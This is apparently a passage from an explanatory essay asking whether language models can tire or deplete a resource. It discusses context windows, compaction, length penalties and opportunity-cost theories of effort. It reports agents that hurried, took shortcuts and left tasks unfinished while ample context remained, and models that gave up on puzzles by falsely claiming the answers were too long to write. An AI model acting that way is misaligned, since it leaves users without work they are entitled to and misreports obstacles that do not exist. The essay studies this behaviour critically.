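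The size of the context window is a capacity, since use doesn't reduce it. But while a conversation keeps all its text, each token uses up room, and the remaining room behaves like a stock. A model with a 200,000-token window that has read and written 150,000 tokens has room for 50,000 more. If one of Anthropic's newer models reaches the limit while answering, it stops there, even if the answer is unfinished.

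Unlike the resource in the strength model, space in the context window doesn't run out faster when the work is harder, unless the model writes more. A page from a telephone directory takes up about as much space as a mathematical proof with the same number of tokens, and reading a token takes up as much as writing one.

Rest doesn't free up room in a model's context window either. Somebody has to delete text, or a program has to replace part of it with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, let four models compact their own text while they answered questions about US government finances or entered machine-learning competitions. A typical compaction cut the text to about a quarter of its length for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and to about half for Kimi K3. GPT-6.1 Sol had to go back for the original text after 19%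 of its compactions. Compaction frees room quickly but loses whatever the summary leaves out, whereas people don't have to forget the morning's work to recover from it.

### A pause and a fresh copy

A person would probably be fresher after an hour's break from a long task, but pausing a model for an hour after it has written 50,000 tokens doesn't change its probabilities for the next token. Those depend on its weights, the text and the stored keys and values, which stay the same during the pause. The model may pick a different token than it would have without the pause, because it usually chooses at random among the likely ones, but the pause doesn't make a good choice more likely.

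In practice, a long pause can add computation, because services don't keep the KV cache for long. According to slides from UT Austin, Anthropic keeps it for five minutes by default, with an option of one hour, and OpenAI typically keeps it for five to ten idle minutes. Once the cache is gone, the service has to recompute the keys and values from the text, which gives the same numbers apart from small rounding differences.

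On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old thinking once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made it keep deleting thinking at every later turn, and users found Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The model did worse because it had lost the record of why it had made its earlier decisions, not because of the pause itself.

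Models often get worse as a text grows longer. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cognitive fatigue", but it is not fatigue in Thorndike's sense because rest can't cure it. That shows only that nothing recovers with time. A resource could still have run down, since some resources, like the fuel in a parked car, don't refill during a pause.

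A language model's earlier work affects its later performance only through the text. An operator can test this by giving the whole text to a second copy of the model that has never written anything. The copy computes the same keys and values from the text and assigns the same probabilities to the next token. If the first model was doing badly after 50,000 tokens, the copy does just as badly from its first token. If the first model gets a short new text instead, it does as well as it ever did.

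If a tired proofreader gives a rested colleague the manuscript and all her notes, her tiredness doesn't pass to the colleague, who should work better than she would have. Commercial services rely on models being different in this respect. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps a log of each session outside the program that runs the model. If that program crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

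Psychologists could run the ego depletion experiment on a language model by giving it a hard task for 40,000 tokens in one condition and an easy task of the same length in the other, then deleting the text of the first task and setting the same second task in both conditions. The true effect would be zero, because nothing would remain of the first task. If they left the text in place, the scores might differ, but a copy that had only read the text of the hard task would do as badly as the model that had written it.

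The copy must get everything the first model was using, including any thinking the service hides from the user. A model whose weights changed as it worked would also fail the test, because its past would be partly outside the text. A prototype by Devoto and colleagues is a subtler exception. When a model summarises an early part of its text, the service normally has to recompute the keys and values of everything that follows. The prototype kept the old ones, which the model had computed before the passage was deleted. This reduced the computation needed to read each request by 4% to 15%, with no measurable change in accuracy. But the old keys and values carry traces of the deleted text, which a fresh copy would not have. If such traces built up over many edits and made the answers worse, the model would have something like wear, and recomputing everything from the text would remove it.

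### The "attention budget"

Engineers nevertheless talk about models as if they had something to use up. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 post for developers, describes an "attention budget" and says that "every new token introduced depletes this budget by some amount". The post's comparison of this budget to people's limited working memory suggests a limit on how much a model can handle at once, whereas "depletes" suggests a supply that runs down.

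In the thought experiments, an hour's pause doesn't restore the budget, and a fresh copy of the model given the same text starts with as little of it. Deleting irrelevant text restores it immediately. Attention therefore seems to get crowded more than used up. The difference hardly affects Anthropic's practical advice to give a model the fewest tokens that will do the job, but it matters to anyone who takes the phrase as evidence that language models get tired.

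Anthropic offers several reasons why attention is scarce. One is that n tokens form n² pairs, so 1,000 tokens form a million pairs and 100,000 form ten billion, and the model's ability to represent these relationships gets "stretched thin". The number of pairs explains why long texts take more computation, since the program does arithmetic for each pair, but it explains mistakes less well. Dilution explains them better, because the attention weights must add up to one, so each token's average share shrinks as the text gets longer.

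Another reason models do worse on long texts is that training texts are more often short than long, so models get less practice at connecting distant passages. This does not involve depletion. Someone who has only edited short articles may lose the thread of a 600-page novel even when she is well rested.

### Agents that hurry near the limit

The behaviour that most resembles fatigue comes from agents, which are models that work through long tasks by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Cognition, a software company, rebuilt its programming agent Devin around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to its report *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the model summarised its progress and rushed to finish as its context window filled, and it sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even though plenty of room remained. Cognition called this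 "context anxiety".

Sonnet 4.5 appears at first sight to conserve a limited resource, since its effort falls while there is still room in its context window. How it detects the limit is partly known, whereas nobody has identified the brain's sensor for a bodily cost. According to Anthropic, the service inserts a line into the model's text giving the size of its window, and another after each command giving the number of tokens remaining. Cognition still found that the model consistently underestimated how much room it had left, and that its estimates were oddly precise.

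A model's estimate of its remaining context depends partly on text and settings, so engineers can change the estimate without changing the usable context. Cognition did roughly this. It used a version of Sonnet 4.5 with a million-token window but capped usage at 200,000 tokens, and the model stopped taking shortcuts. This is a cleaner manipulation than telling people that willpower is unlimited, because nobody can check that the resource itself stayed the same in people. But Cognition published no figures, so it is hard to judge how completely the behaviour disappeared. Anthropic has also advised developers to tell Claude that its context will be compacted automatically, so it shouldn't stop early.

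Anthropic's engineers did the reverse and restored free space in the context window. Their post about harnesses, the programs that run agents, reports that compaction wasn't enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 working well on long tasks, because the model could keep hurrying on the shortened text. They had to do a reset, starting a new agent with an empty window and a written handover. The new agent did better because its text was new, and a copy given the old text would have hurried too. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't hurry and that the resets had become "dead weight". Its window is the same size as Sonnet 4.5's, so the size of the window can't be what makes a model hurry.

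Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied a similar behaviour with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 4,095 for 12 disks. They gave six models puzzles of up to 12 disks and had a panel of other models look for claims that the solution would be too long to write out, though according to the researchers every solution fitted within the limits. Giving up with such a claim accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Attempts that included such a claim were 15 percentage points less accurate, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks.

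Correct answers that contained such a claim were 54% longer than correct answers without one, and wrong answers with such a claim were longer too. The claims may not have caused the extra length, because longer attempts offer more places for one to appear. But there is no sign that the models were conserving tokens, which should have made these attempts shorter.

Igbinedion and colleagues think that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. In attempts that included a claim of this kind, the model overestimated its own token use by 24% on average, and in other attempts it underestimated it by 19%. But the researchers asked for the estimate after the answer, so the model may have given a high figure to match what it had already written.

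They also trained a smaller model on successful reasoning that contained no such claims. On seven-disk puzzles, which they had left out of the training, the rate of these claims fell from 63% to 34%, so the behaviour comes at least partly from training. Accuracy on the same puzzles rose only from 3% to 7%, which suggests the model failed mostly because it couldn't solve them.

Devoto and colleagues observed models hurrying in a way that does save room, by compacting their text early. With no instruction about timing, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% of a 128,000-token allowance, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 16%. When told to consider compacting only at 85%, Kimi K3 typically waited until 84%, and Claude Opus 5.5 hardly ever compacted. The early compaction comes closer to conservation, because the models freed room long before they needed it. It could also lower scores. With allowances of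 128,000 tokens or more and no instruction about timing, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than when the harness compacted the text for them. Devoto and colleagues suggest that training penalties for long runs may have taught Kimi K3 to keep its text short.

Developers can also deliberately give a Claude model a limited stock of tokens. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that lets a developer allot tokens to a task, and the service then inserts a running countdown into the model's text. In Anthropic's example, an agent with 100,000 tokens uses 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200 in three steps and has 81,000 left. As the countdown falls, the model thinks less.

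This has all the parts of the conservation theory: a quantity that falls with use, a reading of that quantity, and a drop in effort as it falls. But the quantity is only a number the developer chose. The computer could keep writing after it reached zero, and Anthropic warns that the model may exceed the budget. Unlike an exhausted person, who can't recover by being told to continue, the model gets a fresh budget with each new user message, even just "Continue", although for now the countdown still includes earlier text that remains in the window.

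Saving a resource makes sense only if it can be used later. An agent has good reason to keep some room in its context window for its final report, because the user may get no report if the window fills up first. When Devoto and colleagues warned Claude Opus 5.5 that a 64,000-token allowance was nearly full, it usually gave its answer straight away, while the other models usually compacted their text and carried on. But an agent that stops with half its window empty can't use the leftover room on its next task, because a new session starts with its own window.

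## Whether a system with no competing goals can have an opportunity cost

The opportunity-cost account doesn't depend on a resource running out, so it could still apply to a language model that has no such resource, but only if the model is giving something up. In the theory of Kurzban and colleagues, this requires a shared capacity, other uses for it, an estimate of what those uses are worth, and a feeling that reduces effort. The simplest test case is a model that has to proofread one report for one user and has nothing else in its context.

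### One request and no alternatives

The first step is fairly well supported. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of internal representations that Claude models can report on, hold in mind and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Only about 25 of these representations are meaningfully active at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The representations' role looks something like that of executive control, which people need for the Stroop task but hardly need for reading.

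However, a person has only one such capacity, while a model has one for every running copy. The proofreader has to leave her page to answer a message, but if a second request arrives for a model, the service can process it separately with the same weights. The two requests may slow each other down on a busy computer, but neither affects the other's reasoning.

The remaining alternatives are within the request. The model could use its tokens on a different approach, stop and answer, or think about something unrelated, which would be the closest equivalent to daydreaming.

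Models can do something like this. The workspace researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the strongest concept in the workspace was "orange". When they told it to calculate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the workspace readings went from "nine" to "seven", though neither number appeared in the text.

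But the model had these thoughts because it was instructed to, and the concept almost never appeared without the instruction. The researchers looked only for concepts they had chosen, so they could have missed other stray thoughts. A larger problem is that a daydream competes with work because it is enjoyable. Developers reward a model during training, usually for what it writes, and nothing rewards it for thinking about oranges while it proofreads. Its side thoughts may have some undetected value to it, but there is no everyday evidence of this, whereas there is everyday evidence that people like to daydream.

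The third step, the estimate, fails because the model has only its weights and its text to use. If the text doesn't mention another request, the model can't detect whether one is waiting or estimate its value. It might have learned in training the approximate usual value of its time, as in the average reward rate, but this would be the same for every request.

In the last step, a signal makes the thinker withdraw effort. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared how long people and reasoning models worked on the same problems, including 400 visual puzzles. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to get longer reasoning from the models. But on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas among models the failed attempts were longer.

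Some people evidently gave up early. The typical person made 16 changes to the grid in the quickest quarter of failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' difficulty showed in their text, since their failed attempts contained more words like "wait" and "hmm" than successful ones of the same length, but the models kept writing.

This pattern calls for caution because each model tried each puzzle only once. Any comparison on a single puzzle is therefore between models, and the weaker ones may simply write more. When Wang separately analysed a different kind of reasoning problem, the models' successful attempts were the longer ones. Still, the main pattern is what the opportunity-cost account would predict if people had something better to do with their time and models didn't. It is also what one would expect from models whose training never penalized length.

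### The operator's cost

Long thinking by a model has an opportunity cost, but the company that runs the model pays it. Suppose a group of chips generates 2,000 tokens a second across all its users. A 20,000-token answer uses ten seconds of the chips' time, which could have produced twenty answers of 1,000 tokens. If the company earns a penny per answer, whatever its length, the long answer costs it 20p in lost sales at a busy time. When nobody else is waiting, it costs little more than the electricity.

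The opportunity cost of using a model's computing capacity fits Kurzban's first two steps very well, since the capacity is limited and its next-best use changes from hour to hour. But the operator bears this cost, just as a taxi driver, rather than the taxi, bears the cost of a long fare. The model proofreads a report the same way whether there are no other users or a million.

Operators can impose some of the opportunity cost on a model during training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement of its new reasoning model, explains that serving billions of users requires efficient use of reasoning tokens, so Meta trained the model to be correct "subject to a penalty on thinking time". On some tests, such as a mathematics competition for American school students, the model first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then made it compress its reasoning into far fewer tokens,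 after which it lengthened its answers again and improved further.

### A price for every token

A length penalty is a deduction from the training reward for each token a model writes. In its simplest form,

reward = accuracy − price × tokens.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001, then 1,000 extra tokens subtract 0.1, so they are worth writing only if they raise accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

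| Problem | Tokens | Accuracy | Deduction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Easier | 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Harder | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Harder | 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Training with this reward pushes the model towards the short answer on the easier problem and the long answer on the harder one, although the long answer is more accurate on both. Without the penalty, training would not favor stopping at 1,000 tokens on either problem.

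*StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports the effects of training models with a penalty for reasoning beyond a set number of tokens. Before this training, its smallest model used about 2,100 tokens of reasoning and got 60.4% of the items on one test right. A threshold of 512 tokens cut its reasoning by about half and lowered its accuracy to 52.9%. Training without a penalty raised accuracy to 61.7% but made the reasoning 40% longer, and about a third of the answers hit the 4,096-token limit before they were finished. With a threshold of 3,072 tokens, only about a tenth did, so the moderate penalty also taught the model to finish more of its answers.

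A model trained with a length penalty has something close to the intrinsic cost of control that Kool and Botvinick proposed for people. It tends to write no more than it needs to, whatever else is going on. Evolution may have turned a frequent opportunity cost into a fixed dislike in people, but that is only a conjecture. We know that something like this happened with the length penalty, because Meta gave its reason for using one. Training gave the model a habit of brevity because long answers had an opportunity cost for the company.

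The model's habit of brevity isn't fatigue, because the penalty for length is constant and the model is as brief on its first request as on its hundredth. The penalty also applies only during training.

A constant length penalty shouldn't tire a model within a single long answer, because the penalty for each additional token stays the same. According to *Feeling the force*, Kurzban's theory predicts that when the reward for a task is fixed, the balance of cost and reward gets worse the longer a person works. A length penalty has the same effect on the model's total, since a model that has written 5,000 tokens has already lost 0.5 of the 1 point it can earn for a right answer. But it has lost those 0.5 points whether or not it stops. Writing another 1,000 tokens would lose it 0.1 more, which is still worthwhile if they raise its accuracy by more than 0.1.

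Some developers vary the penalty per token. The *StartLux-Decision* penalty is zero for early tokens and high for later ones, so it rises as an answer gets longer and resets at the next question. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes a penalty that is lower per token for hard questions, with difficulty estimated from how often the model answers correctly in several attempts. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes to Su and Cardie a scheme in which the penalty changes with the model's accuracy during training.

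None of these penalties depends on what else the model could be doing. The adaptive penalty is even the opposite of the human pattern, because it penalizes each token least where the thinking is hardest.

### Agents with a choice

An agent with several tasks more plausibly has an opportunity cost than a model with one request. Suppose an agent has 20,000 tokens left and two faults to fix in a program. Using the tokens on the first fault would raise the chance of fixing it from 60% to 70%, while using them on the second would raise the chance of fixing that one from 50% to 75%. If the agent continues with the first fault, it gains 10 percentage points and gives up 25. Those 25 points are an opportunity cost in the ordinary sense, and an agent trained to fix as many faults as possible should switch to the second fault.

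The opportunity cost exists only because the two faults share one budget. If the operator starts a second copy with its own 20,000 tokens, the agent can finish work on the first fault without giving anything up. People can't copy themselves to escape their opportunity costs, which is a large part of why the proofreader's message bothers her.

AI agents do change their priorities during difficult work. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) ran 120 simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 did jobs such as registering patients in an emergency department, while technical faults, upset people and staff shortages piled up over three rounds. After the first round, 5 of the 120 action plans changed or postponed the original task. After the third, 115 did. This resembles the tired person in Hockey's theory who lowers her standards or drops a goal. But the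 agents switched because the faults had blocked the original task and made carrying on pointless, not because anyone had offered them something better.

Researchers can also study what models would rather do by letting them end conversations. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models three ways to do this: a tool, a special phrase, and a question asking whether they wanted to go on. When models continued real conversations between people and chatbots, they ended between 0.28% and 32% of them, depending on the model and the method. The researchers think the true range is closer to 0.06% to 7%, because some exits were false alarms and models left more often when a different model had written the earlier replies.

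The researchers sorted the situations in which models left conversations, which included users being abusive, asking for something harmful or disgusting, or insisting that they, not the model, were the assistant. One small model left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake and it stopped trusting itself to give accurate information. No category covered leaving because the work had become tedious or because the model had something better to do. However, most of the tests had no more than two or three user messages, so they could have missed a tendency to leave after long work. The researchers suggest studying long, frustrating conversations separately.

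Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced a similar option in its consumer chat service. The models may use it only as a last resort with persistently abusive or harmful users, or when a user asks them to. Anthropic's stated reason is that the models showed a consistent aversion to harm in tests, including "a pattern of apparent distress" with users who wanted harmful content. The company also says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status.

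Both cases are evidence of something like preferences, which the second and third steps of the theory require. But these are preferences against the present conversation, and a guest who leaves a party because someone insulted her may have nowhere else to go. When Claude ends a chat, the user can open a new one immediately, but the copy that left does nothing afterwards, so it has no next-best use of its time to compare with staying. Ensign and colleagues mention that developers also give models exits to curb overthinking and to stop agents that have already failed. This saves computing time, which is again a cost to the operator.

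### When a model says it is tired

A chatbot can say that it is tired, and users sometimes invite it to. In one example prompt from the exit study, the user tells the model that it sounds tired and asks whether it ever gets to rest. In Kurzban's theory, the feeling of effort is how a person experiences an estimate of lost opportunities, so a chatbot's truthful report of tiredness would be evidence that it makes such an estimate.

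The simpler explanation is that the model is copying people. Language models learn from human writing, including many descriptions of being tired. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that when researchers asked a chat model for a diary entry written as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human life, with details such as walks by a river, morning birdsong and, in one example, a slight heaviness in the head. The model has no body, so that last detail must come from human writing.

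*Who Put the I in AI?* applies the same reasoning to a model's denials. A chat model that calls itself a program without feelings also learned to say so from text, in this case examples of how assistants talk. If imitation is a reason to ignore the diary, it is also a reason to ignore the denial, and neither helps us decide whether the model gets tired.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model plays characters, and that the same model can play one who claims to be conscious and one who denies it. Questionnaires don't solve this problem. Prompts that would make a person anxious raise models' scores on anxiety questionnaires, and relaxation prompts partly lower them, but a model can produce that pattern from training text about anxious people.

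Bai's agents show the same ambiguity with workload. After each round they filled in a standard questionnaire that scores workload from 0 to 100, and their average rose from 29 to 51 to 66. Their average rating of negative emotions, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.0 before any problems to 2.6 at the end. Yet the researchers found mentions of strain in only 7 of the agents' 720 plans and private assessments.

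The scores are easy to explain without tiredness, since anyone who read about three rounds of worsening trouble would rate the job as harder after the third than after the first. The lack of any mention of tiredness in the plans proves little either, because developers train assistants to sound helpful. Bai and colleagues treat the scores as reports prompted by the questionnaire and make no claim about experience.

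Some evidence suggests that models' reports about themselves are more than imitation. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that suppressing internal features linked to role-play and deception made claims of experience much more common. If those claims were a performance, they should have become rarer. In the workspace study, researchers planted the concept "lightning" in a model's internal activity while it read a question about whether anyone had implanted a thought, and the model reported lightning.

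The lightning experiment is the more useful of the two because the researchers knew the right answer. It shows that a model's report can depend on its internal state. But nobody has shown this for tiredness, and a model could accurately report an internal "tired" concept that it had activated only because tired people write that way after a long job. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) argues more generally that nobody has specified what evidence would show that a machine's state corresponds to a human process and not just to text about one.

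### What it would take

Some of the missing mechanisms already exist. *Re-FORC* (2025) predicts how much more reasoning would improve an answer, subtracts a penalty for the computing required, and stops when the predicted improvement no longer outweighs the penalty. This provides an estimate of value and a signal that reduces effort. The method can also make another attempt or hand the problem to a different model, which gives it a limited kind of alternative. Compared with an earlier method, it reduced a small reasoning model's computing by an average of 26% without making its answers less accurate. The developers set the penalty as a fixed number.

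*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a separate component reads an agent's reasoning at regular checkpoints and decides whether the agent should act or keep reasoning. Its objective is to maximise γ^t × p, where t is the number of checkpoints so far, p is the chance that the agent would already choose the same action as after its full reasoning, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1.

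Suppose p is 0.70 now and one more checkpoint would raise it to 0.75. If γ is 0.95, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71, so the agent should wait. If γ is 0.90, waiting is worth only 0.68, so the agent should act now. Since the component takes γ as an input, an operator could lower γ when many requests were waiting. The agent would then think less in the evening rush and more at night, and someone who saw only its answers might conclude that it got tired towards the end of the day.

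That agent would meet most of the conditions of the 2013 theory, because several tasks share its capacity, the value of the other tasks changes, and a signal reduces its effort. But the signal would depend on the needs of other users, and the agent's own work would not raise it. An agent that had been idle all day would therefore hurry as much at seven in the evening as one that had worked since morning.

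An opportunity cost could produce fatigue only if it rose with the agent's own work and fell when the agent stopped. This could happen if, as in the replay theory, the agent stored its experience as it worked and learned from it only when it paused. But the operator could run the learning on other chips and update the working agent afterwards, so the agent would never need to stop. The account would therefore apply only to a system that could not act and learn at the same time, such as a robot with one small computer on board.

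Researchers could already test for the effect of alternatives by giving a model the same question in texts of equal length and varying only the value of a second task that it could start as soon as it answered. If the opportunity-cost account applies, the model should think for less time and do worse when the second task is worth more. Training text contains many descriptions of people rushing their work to get to something better, so a model might imitate them if the second task were described in words. The researchers could instead mark the task's value with arbitrary symbols whose meaning the model learned only from rewards in training. They could also check whether anything in the model's workspace rose with the value of the waiting task before its reasoning got shorter. If its answers got worse as that value rose, the model would fit the theory better than the volunteers in Embrey's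 experiments, who did n-back just as well with a video game waiting.
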